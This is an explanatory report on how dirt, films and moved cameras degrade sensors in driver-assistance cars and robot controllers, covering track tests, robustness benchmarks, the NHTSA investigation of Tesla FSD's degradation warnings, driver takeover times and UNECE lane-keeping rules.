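For the sensor tests, a car carried two cameras, four radars and four lidars on its roof. It either followed a second car at varying distances or weaved towards the second car while that car stood still. Precise satellite positioning in both cars gave the true distance between them.

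The losses varied widely. With the other car 13 metres ahead, the most expensive lidar normally received 2,050 points from it, but only 62 through the most heavily sandblasted sheet. Another lidar still received 425 of its usual 666 points through the heaviest sealant. The one camera the team evaluated usually detected the car from about as far away as before, but behind as few as three coats of shellac it never detected the car in three of the four manoeuvres.

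In the stationary tests, the filler and mesh affected the 77-gigahertz radars less than the 24-gigahertz radars because of their shorter wavelength. Waves at 77 gigahertz are 3.9 millimetres long, whereas waves at 24 gigahertz are 12.5 millimetres long and have trouble passing through mesh with holes of 3 to 4 millimetres.

The radar coverings generally changed the strength of the echoes more than the other car's measured position. That result may be too favourable, because the researchers used satellite positions to pick out the lidar and radar points that belonged to that car. A car on the road has to find those points without that help, among far more objects than there were on the nearly empty test track.

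### Three cars, one of which stopped braking

The three production cars all combined data from a radar and a windscreen camera. The team tested collision warning and automatic emergency braking by driving each car at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) towards a stationary soft dummy car, with the radar covered and the camera clear.

Vehicles 2 and 3 warned and braked under all 15 radar coverings. Vehicle 1 did so under only some of them:

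| Covering over Vehicle 1's radar | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop sealant | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Body filler over mesh | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Failed |

The team skipped the last steel-reinforced sample because the two thinner ones had already disabled both functions. Warning and braking always worked or failed together, so a driver whose car wasn't going to brake would not have heard the collision alarm either.

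The separate sensor tests would not have predicted this pattern. Plain epoxy significantly reduced the number of echoes on two of the radar channels but had no effect on any of the cars. Blacktop sealant had little effect on the radars tested separately but disabled Vehicle 1. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Vehicle 1's software may rely more on echo strength, which the coverings changed a lot.

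Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, engaged on all three cars despite the coverings. It has more time to find its target than emergency braking does, and the uncovered camera could help. Sensor fusion probably also explains much of the success of Vehicles 2 and 3. Stowe and colleagues found that some systems kept a function running even when one sensor had failed completely. But the tests never covered the camera and the radar at the same time, as years of road grime might.

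The low speed also made the task easier. The team chose the lowest speed at which the functions worked, on the advice of its safety committee. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 31 metres from 50. A radar that could detect the dummy from no farther than 25 metres away would therefore let the car stop in time at 25 miles per hour but not at 50. Each condition was also tested only once. If a covering made the braking fail three times in ten, a single run would still have a 70 per cent chance of success.

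### Lane markings that the clean camera missed

The lane tests used Vehicles 1 and 3 with the camera covered, on a straight track at 35 miles per hour. The left line was dashed and yellow, and the right one solid and white. Researchers compared a video of the road with the detected lines shown on the car's dashboard. They counted one error when the car detected a line but crossed it without giving a warning, and two when it neither detected the line nor gave a warning.

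Vehicle 1 failed to detect the left line about 60 per cent of the time even with nothing on its camera. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced its detection of both lines, while the plastic vapour affected mainly the left one. Vehicle 3 did much better overall, and did worst with heavy sandblasting and with light and medium shellac.

The poor baseline makes it hard to say how much of Vehicle 1's trouble detecting the left line came from the coverings. There was only one clean run, so nobody knows how much a second would have differed. If the clean camera might miss the line 40 per cent of the time on one run and 80 per cent on the next, a film that seems to raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points may have had no effect. The results for the right line are more convincing because Vehicle 1 detected it much better without a covering.

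The team made 21 lane runs in all. They tested Vehicle 3 with every strength of every covering, which apparently leaves five runs for Vehicle 1.

Poor baseline performance also makes degradation harder for drivers to notice. A driver whose lane display flickers on and off every day has no reason to suspect a film on the windscreen when the display flickers a little more.

### When the cars gave a warning

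The researchers put the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy in front of Vehicle 1's radar and repeated the braking test to see whether the car monitored the sensor. The car reported a fault only after about three runs, or some 15 minutes. The dashboard then showed that cruise control was unavailable, that emergency braking was off and that the car needed a service. When the researchers removed the covering and restarted the car, all the functions returned.

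| Car | Emergency braking with a covered radar | Fault warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Failed in 6 of 14 conditions | After about 15 minutes under the heaviest covering |
| Vehicle 2 | Worked in all 15 | None |
| Vehicle 3 | Worked in all 15 | Yes, during the tests |

Vehicle 1 gave no warning during those 15 minutes, although the function had already failed, so the warning had a negative lead time. The delay is short compared with the months over which tar builds up, but it could matter on short trips. Restarting the car cleared the fault, and if it also resets the progress towards a warning, a driver who makes only ten-minute trips might never see one. The tests did not check this. They also did not time the warning under the lighter coverings that had disabled the braking, where a fault may be harder for the car to detect.

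Vehicle 3 gave a warning while its braking still worked. This could be the early warning a driver needs or a false alarm that drivers learn to ignore. We can't tell which, because no covering was bad enough to make Vehicle 3 fail.

Vehicle 2 gave no warning, and its braking did not require one. But if the car was relying on the camera alone, it had lost its backup without alerting the driver, and a greasy windscreen could later disable the braking altogether. Only a test with both sensors covered would reveal this hidden failure.

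The manufacturers' accounts only partly fit these results. In the 2020 interviews, several said their cars would disable an assistance function if a health check found that its performance had degraded. Stowe and colleagues write that their limited tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. Vehicle 1 did eventually switch the functions off and warn the driver, but only after it had failed to brake for the dummy. This weakens the argument that the driver remains responsible, because drivers can take over when a function has visibly failed but can hardly allow for the loss of emergency braking if they don't know about it.

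Other interviewees were more cautious. Some systems switch off at once, while others first estimate how far the sensor can still detect objects. One interviewee said a sensor with 75 per cent of its surface blocked may keep half its range, which may or may not be enough for the function. A few systems may carry on, particularly when the degradation is hard to measure, as slow wear is likely to be.

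Suppliers can provide detailed diagnoses, but the carmaker decides what the driver sees. Interviewees worried that too much detail would confuse or distract people, especially on a busy motorway. That is a sensible reason to keep the message short, but not to omit it.

### Why more degradation can do less harm

In several tests, a heavier covering gave better results than a lighter one. Vehicle 3 made fewer lane errors with 12 coats of shellac than with 3 or 6. It made hardly any with medium sealant, but had trouble with both light and heavy sealant. One of the 24-gigahertz radars tracked the other car more often through the heaviest filler and mesh than through the lighter versions.

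The samples differed in more than thickness, which partly explains the result. The researchers noticed fewer air bubbles in the heaviest shellac, and bubbles bend light. Clear sealant can also act as a lens, and in some cases may have strengthened the returning signal. For a camera, a film's unevenness often matters more than its thickness, so a thick, smooth film can be better than a thin, lumpy one.

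Radar coverings can also remove unwanted signals. When a covering weakens every echo, the faintest ones disappear first, and these often come from something other than the car ahead. The software can interpret the remaining strong echoes more easily. Losing the faint echoes can also raise the average echo strength, even though the radar has lost information. For example, three echoes with strengths of 1, 2 and 9 have an average of 4, but if the two weakest disappear, the average rises to 9.

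A light layer of spruce needles may have had a similar effect. On one radar, it raised the average echo strength from about −6 to 8 decibels, a factor of 25. A health monitor that tracked average strength would have shown an improvement. The number of echoes is a safer measure, though it also falls when fewer objects are in view.

Chance is another possible reason, since single runs vary. With no covering, one lidar recorded 495 points from a car 13 metres ahead. With increasingly thick layers of sealant, it recorded 428, 454 and 303. The small rise from 428 to 454 may be chance. Whatever the reason, a workshop can't safely assume that a car that passes a test with a heavy film on its sensor will also pass with a lighter one.

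### Mud in front of object detectors

Carmakers don't publish their perception software, so outside researchers mostly test freely available object detectors. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* (2019) found that standard detectors kept 30 to 60 per cent of their original performance on artificially damaged images. Training them on pictures repainted in other styles made them substantially more robust.

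For *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), researchers at Széchenyi István University in Hungary tested six families of detectors on six simulated traffic scenes, adding mud to the camera image in ten increasing steps. All six families, including recent versions of YOLO, lost accuracy as the mud spread. The smallest networks suffered most. Medium-sized networks offered the best balance of robustness and computing demand, and the largest added little further robustness.

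The position of the mud mattered as well as the amount. Mud did particular harm near the centre of the image, where distant traffic usually appears on a forward camera. With the 81-degree camera from the earlier example, a car 100 metres ahead is about 26 pixels wide, or 1 per cent of the image's width. A monitor that reports only the percentage of the lens that is dirty can therefore rate a dangerous patch as minor. Test images can also hide the effect of position. *Occluded nuScenes* spreads its artificial dirt fairly evenly, over every cell of a 10-by-10 grid.

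The Hungarian paper also summarises wind-tunnel experiments with artificial rain by Pao and colleagues (2024). Detection generally worked better behind water-repellent lenses than behind lenses on which water spreads out, which supports using water-repellent coatings on a moving car.

A drop in detection accuracy doesn't translate directly into crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) bypassed the sensors and altered the information that the driving software receives from perception. They ran 18,356 simulations of self-driving cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with an error added. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift did not, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle.

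That difference fits the earlier comparison of a turned camera with a shifted one. The result for linear drift doesn't show that such drift is safe, because it covers only one type of junction and the cars had less room to spare if anything else went wrong. That loss wouldn't show up in crash statistics. An operator might detect it by logging how closely its cars pass other vehicles, if it measured the distances with something other than the drifting sensor.

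### Robot controllers when a camera moves

None of the coverings in the production-car tests imitated a camera that has turned on its mount. The most extensive recent evidence on moved cameras comes from robot arms. Many of these arms now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

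In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated such tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the position of the camera overlooking the scene or the image quality. The table gives the percentage success rates for six of their ten models.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Image noise or blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1 | 59.7 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 51.4 |
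| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 19.3 |

Average success across all ten models fell from 91 per cent to 28 per cent when the camera moved, and to 51 per cent when the image was noisy or blurred. A high score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of either result, as UniVLA's results show.

Many of the camera movements were far larger than wear would cause. Fei and colleagues placed the camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. Only the turns on the spot resemble a loose bracket. An object half a metre away appears to shift by about 17 millimetres with a 2-degree turn and about 88 millimetres with a 10-degree turn. The published scores combine all three kinds of movement, so they don't show the effect of a 1-degree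 turn.

The models are sensitive because they have no separate calibration. They work directly from flat images without being told where the camera is, and *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes their failures to overfitting to the viewpoints in their training data. In effect, the camera's position is stored across the network's millions of parameters, so a technician can't look it up, compare it with a target board and correct it, as they can with a car.

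*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes another cause. Most models express movements in fixed coordinates, so the same task, such as reaching for a cup, can require quite different numbers from one setup to the next. The paper's model sets its coordinates from the camera image, and it succeeded in 69.7 per cent of tasks when the camera had been moved.

### How a second camera hides the problem

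The first two rows of the table differ mainly in whether the model used a camera on the robot's wrist, which stayed in place while the scene camera moved. The wrist camera raised success from 16.8 to 59.7 per cent when the scene camera was moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera completely, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time.

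Having a wrist camera helps the robot but complicates the measurement, because a model can score well either by tolerating the moved scene camera or by relying on the wrist camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore describes tests with the wrist camera masked throughout. Operators face the same ambiguity as with Vehicle 2, and may not notice that the scene camera has moved as long as the wrist camera works.

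Later models have improved unevenly:

- The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 88.1 per cent of tasks with noisy images, the best result in its comparison, but in only 9.8 per cent with a moved camera.
- In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 per cent over all seven kinds of change, ahead of every competitor in its comparison. With a moved camera it managed 60.9 per cent, 14.9 points behind the best of them.

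An overall score can thus hide a serious weakness to the fault that leaves an image sharp. Varied training data help most. When Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered conditions, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. However, the same automated process produced both the training runs and the test, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with these particular changes.

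### Little loss at first, then a collapse

Image damage often does little harm up to a point and then a great deal. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives success rates, in per cent, for 600 attempts at each of five levels of visual stress:

| Model | None | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.2 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
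| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| UniVLA | 96.2 | 95.7 | 69.7 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA did better at level 1 than with clean images. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance if the attempts were independent. Some cars similarly did better behind a heavier film. UniVLA lost almost none of its success rate at level 1 and nearly all of it by level 3. An operator who waited for the success rate of a robot using such a model to fall would get a late warning.

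How much degradation a robot can tolerate also depends on the task. In one set of results in *StableVLA* (2026), strong blur cut the success rate from 72.2 to 11.6 per cent on tasks that test spatial relations, but only from 96.0 to 82.2 per cent on tasks that test object recognition. A robot with a worn lens can therefore remain usable for some jobs but not others.

Some developers try to correct the damage while the robot works. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) proposes repairing the images before the model receives them. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) describes SALT, a method with a gate whose threshold the researchers set using undisturbed runs. On three sets of tasks, damaged images reduced the average success rate of a small model, SmolVLA, from 87.0 to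 74.3 per cent. SALT raised it to 79.4 per cent, recovering less than half of the loss. On clean images, SALT lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The gate might be useful in itself if it also notified the operator.

These robot tests record only success or failure, so an arm that stops safely scores the same as one that knocks over a glass. Readers therefore can't tell from the published success rates which failures came without warning. Nearly all of these rates also come from simulation.

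An operator can get an external warning by giving the robot the same simple task every night. OpenVLA-OFT normally succeeds roughly 97 per cent of the time, but only about 60 per cent after its camera has moved. If a robot with those success rates makes ten attempts a night, and two or more failures trigger an inspection, the test will catch the moved camera about 95 per cent of the time. A healthy robot will fail the test on about 3.5 per cent of nights, or about once a month. The task should need the scene camera, and the wrist camera should be covered because it may otherwise hide the fault again.

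## What the Tesla investigation shows about warning the driver

In the track tests by Stowe and colleagues, one car took about 15 minutes to report that its radar was covered. On a public road, a warning has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, concerns this timing. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and follows a route under the driver's supervision.

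The case concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, not dirt built up on a lens or a camera that has slipped on its mount. It is still relevant to gradual degradation because NHTSA is examining the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla's cars would need the same ability in order to detect a greasy lens.

### From the fatal crash to the engineering analysis

Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla sent the system to existing and new cars as a software update.

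On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. KQED identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA gives only the dates.

The investigation began that October with four crashes, which NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists, and has grown since:

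| Date | Step | Crashes | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Preliminary evaluation PE24031 opens | 4 | 2,410,002 |
| 18 March 2026 | Upgrade to engineering analysis EA26002 | 9, plus 6 possibly related incidents | 3,203,754 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information | 9 | All US Teslas that have ever used FSD |

NHTSA also narrowed its allegation. In 2024, it alleged that FSD failed to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, it has alleged that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The main question is therefore now whether FSD detects its own loss of visibility, rather than how well it drives in fog.

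An engineering analysis is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, it typically takes up to 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027. Tesla's answers to the July requests were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about individual crashes, design changes and driver alerts. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall, closure or public version of the answers.

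### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers also revealed crashes beyond the original four. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A vehicle that disappears from the software's view can be a warning sign. If FSD has been following a car 60 metres ahead and the car vanishes within a tenth of a second, without turning off or changing lanes, the cameras have most likely stopped detecting it. Software could check for such impossible disappearances, much as the technicians on the ground checked whether the frozen vanes' readings made physical sense. The check would not help if the software had never detected the car ahead.

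NHTSA can't tell from nine crashes how often the degradation detection system fails. If the system warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is no crash and usually no report, so a list of crashes consists almost entirely of failures. To calculate the failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encountered dangerous glare or fog and how often it warned the driver in time.

The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for some of this. Tesla has to give the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detection software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It must also state how many of its training images show fog, glare or airborne dust. NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking, including whether they made the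 system miss more real cases. The stricter alarm threshold in the earlier example involved the same trade-off.

NHTSA also requires Tesla to report, for each kind of poor visibility, the time from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and the times from recognition to the alert and to the handover to the driver. These separate times would show whether a four-second delay, for example, came from slow recognition, which calls for a better detector, or from software that recognises the problem at once but waits before alerting the driver, which may need only a different setting.

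### Crash reports and what they leave out

NHTSA learned of most of the nine crashes through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires carmakers to report crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The order includes this 30-second window because a system may hand over control or switch off just before a collision. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels a kilometre in 30 seconds.

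The reports have several gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A search for glare crashes will miss any that nobody labelled as involving glare. NHTSA lists report numbers under the order for only seven of the nine crashes and gives the manufacturer as the source for the other two. A separate inquiry covers Tesla's crash reporting in general.

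The public also sees less than NHTSA does. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla reported for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four were fatal. For each of these, Tesla redacted the crash description, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. In one, a Model 3 turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland shortly after midnight, and three people died. The published fields don't show whether the cameras had detected the motorcycle. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three further deadly crashes and the same problem with redacted records.

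The count may be rising because more cars are using the software for more miles, so it does not show that the software is getting worse. A system that was engaged during a crash also did not necessarily cause it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow the agency to calculate crash rates.

Tesla has legal support for much of this secrecy. The Washington Post sued for access to the records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold crash descriptions and version data because disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position, but was not persuaded that releasing the operating-area data would. A dirty lens would most likely be mentioned in the crash description, so outsiders can't use these reports to find out how often dirt contributes to crashes.

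The investigation file has similar gaps. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that the company's first set of answers would show competitors how its technology and internal investigations work, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla asked for permanent confidentiality. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on another 8 in March 2026. Most of what the public knows about the degradation detection system therefore comes from NHTSA's summaries.

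### Tesla's case

Tesla first argues that the driver is responsible. In April 2024 it briefed NHTSA on how it uses its manual, on-screen messages and a YouTube video to tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control. It has made the same argument in court, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. On this view, a driver who meets fog should slow down or take over without waiting for an alert, as in any other car.

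The argument is reasonable for thick fog, which the driver can see. It is weaker for glare, because a driver with a sun visor may see the road well while glare blinds a camera a short distance away. It is weakest for faults inside the camera. Electrek points out that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the driver may not know unless they look at the camera's picture. This is Electrek's observation, not an NHTSA finding, but a supervising driver who doesn't check the picture would depend entirely on the warning to learn of such a fault.

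Tesla's second argument is that its software keeps improving. It analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update begun in June 2024 "may have affected" three of them if the cars had been running it. Even on Tesla's analysis, the update would probably not have changed the other six. Nine crashes are too small a sample of the old system's failures to show much about the update's overall benefit. But NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the engineering analysis, extends the concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". NHTSA did not know at that point when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

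Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had solved the problem of glare with a technique called direct photon counting. A camera normally passes its readings through an image processor, which compresses a very wide range of brightness into an ordinary picture. This can turn the area around the sun white even though the sensor recorded some detail there. Musk said Tesla's software bypasses the processor and uses the raw readings.

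That should help when the processor has discarded the detail. It can't help when strong light has pushed the pixels to their maximum, and it only partly helps when something scatters sunlight across the image. Suppose the background sends 1,000 photons to a pixel and a pedestrian in dark clothes sends 800. A photon count of *N* varies randomly by about √*N*, here 32, so the difference of 200 is about six times the random variation. If a film on the windscreen scatters another 9,000 photons of sunlight into every pixel, the counts become 10,000 and 9,800. The difference is still 200, but the random variation has risen to 100, so the pedestrian stands out only a third as clearly. Averaging several pixels or frames recovers part of the loss, but it blurs fine detail or takes more time.

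NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use photon counting. It has also asked Tesla to assess whether the method would have made a difference in each crash.

*NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Musk told Electrek's editor that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to do without it. NHTSA is now asking for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to changes in the degradation detection system. Electrek expects the document to show that Tesla knew of a safety gap. The title suggests this, but the contents are not public, so it is not publicly known what tests the document reports or whether Tesla's management accepted its conclusions.

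### What drivers may not have known

The regulator is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see well enough, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver who doesn't know that glare is impairing the cameras has no particular reason to take over at that moment.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons and any studies of how the change affected drivers. The change may have been justified if the alert came up often and seldom required action, because drivers would have learned to ignore a red message with a chime. But a driver looking at the road can miss a silent yellow message, and a driver looking at a phone almost certainly will. The benefit of fewer annoying alerts therefore has to be weighed against the serious ones that drivers miss.

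Tesla's publicity may also have influenced what drivers expected. NHTSA has listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked about texting while FSD was driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

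Before it opened the investigation, NHTSA complained in a May 2024 email that Tesla's social media account had promoted posts showing inattentive drivers, which conflicted with what Tesla had told the agency about vigilance. The email is attached to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The posts are evidence of mixed messages, but they don't show what the drivers in the nine crashes had read or believed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any research on what its customers understand about FSD's limits.

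### How far a car travels during a takeover

Researchers measure takeover time from when a car asks the driver to take control until the driver steers, brakes or switches off the automation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest takeover took almost 26 seconds. The average was about 3 seconds in the earlier experiments they reviewed, many of which involved an urgent hazard.

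If a car travels at speed *v*, the driver needs *t* seconds to take over, and the car then brakes at *a*, it stops after

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 120 kilometres per hour (33.3 metres per second), a car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared stops in 69 metres. The table adds the distance covered before the driver brakes. Its last column gives the highest speed at which the car could stop in time if an obstacle appears out of fog 100 metres ahead, the alert comes at that moment, and the car takes no action itself. The first row assumes an attentive driver in an ordinary car.

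| Time before braking | Distance before braking at 120 km/h | Total stopping distance | Highest speed for stopping within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds (driving by hand) | 50 m | 119 m | 107 km/h |
| 3 seconds (average of earlier experiments) | 100 m | 169 m | 82 km/h |
| 4.6 seconds (monitoring the car) | 153 m | 223 m | 63 km/h |
| 6.1 seconds (reading) | 203 m | 273 m | 51 km/h |

An alert one second before impact gives the driver 33 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle at full speed in every row. The alert would have to come at least 223 metres before the obstacle, or 6.7 seconds at 120 kilometres per hour, to be useful to the typical monitoring driver in the simulator. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, neither the cameras nor the driver can see the obstacle that early, so the warning has to respond to the fog before any obstacle is visible. Slowing the car automatically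 would also help, and NHTSA has asked whether FSD brakes or slows down before it hands control to the driver.

The simulator times don't transfer directly to FSD. FSD drivers are supposed to be watching the road and may react as fast as if they were driving by hand. However, a driver who has touched the controls may not yet be fully in control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

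*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. They took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none, which is evidence against removing a chime. However, these results concern requests to take over immediately, and a message about degraded vision may be meant only to make the driver more alert.

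### Watching the road and still crashing

Automation becomes harder to supervise as it improves. A driver who has to correct the steering every few minutes stays involved, but one who hasn't had to intervene for weeks gets little practice and has less reason to expect trouble.

In a four-week field trial by researchers from IIHS and MIT (Reagan and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*), 20 volunteers drove cars with adaptive cruise control, some of which also steered to stay centred in the lane. After a month, drivers using lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few volunteers, but the trial took place on real roads and lasted long enough for habits to form.

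Cars can monitor the driver's eyes and hands and give a warning when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how much this helps (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly until it failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still drove into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had seen the obstacle but expected the car to respond to it.

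This is a serious problem for the argument that the driver is responsible, because these drivers had been told what to do and were doing most of it. The other 72 per cent avoided the crash, so supervision was still useful. The drivers who crashed did not know that the car was not going to brake. A degradation warning can give drivers part of that knowledge by telling them that the cameras' view is poor, even when the system has not detected an obstacle.

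### What glare can show about a dirty lens

Glare and dust can blind a camera within a second, while a film may take months to form. A delay of several minutes would hardly matter for such gradual soiling, so the late alerts in the Tesla crashes are weak evidence that the system would warn too late about it. The crashes in which the system missed the impairment completely are more worrying, because fog and a greasy film both reduce contrast across the image. The fog, glare or dust in these crashes was bad enough to contribute to a collision, and a monitor that misses such strong impairment may well miss a thin film. The investigation provides almost no evidence about misaligned cameras, whose images stay sharp.

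NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the car "cannot clear", such as dust in the air, and excludes those that wipers, headlights or exposure settings can handle. In its July letter, NHTSA touches on dirt only once, when it asks about improved camera cleaning and handling of blocked views in a software version from December 2024. For each crash, NHTSA requests the software version, alerts, speed and available recordings, but doesn't specifically ask about the condition of the windscreen or lens.

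That leaves a possible link between the windscreen's condition and glare unexamined. A film or fine scratches on the glass may do little harm on a cloudy day but spread light over the whole image when the sun is low. A crash in those conditions would count as a glare crash, even if a clean windscreen would have prevented it. Investigators could test for this by photographing the same scene through the car's windscreen and through a new one, with a bright lamp near the edge of the view. They would need to do this before anyone cleaned or replaced the glass.

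A warning about a film on the glass doesn't have to interrupt the driver in traffic. If the software detects on a bright morning that the sun washes out more of the image than it did when the car was new, it can prompt the owner to clean the glass after parking. If the warning comes only when the cameras can no longer detect the car ahead, the driver has the same few seconds to react as in fog.

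## What certification rules require

Whether a car must detect a film on its windscreen depends partly on where it is sold. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, largely under rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes afterwards. Engineers in both systems also follow standards from bodies such as ISO. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

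Certification rules differ on whether the machine must detect a degraded sensor, whether there is a limit on acceptable degradation, who does the testing, and whether any duty continues once the machine is in service. Few rules are strict on all four points.

### A limit in metres for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 kilometres per hour and prompt the driver to take over when they can't continue. In paragraph 7.1.1, UNECE sets minimum distances at which the system must detect what is ahead. The last two columns of the table follow from the regulation's assumed braking rate of 5 metres per second squared.

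| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 63 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

If a car just meets the 150-metre minimum range and a film cuts that by a tenth, to 135 metres, the system has only about an eighth of a second to react at full speed. The same paragraph requires the system to lower its maximum speed when its actual range falls, and by the regulation's figures 135 metres is enough for about 122 km/h. This suits gradual degradation because the car loses a little speed rather than the whole function, but it works only if the car can detect that its range has fallen.

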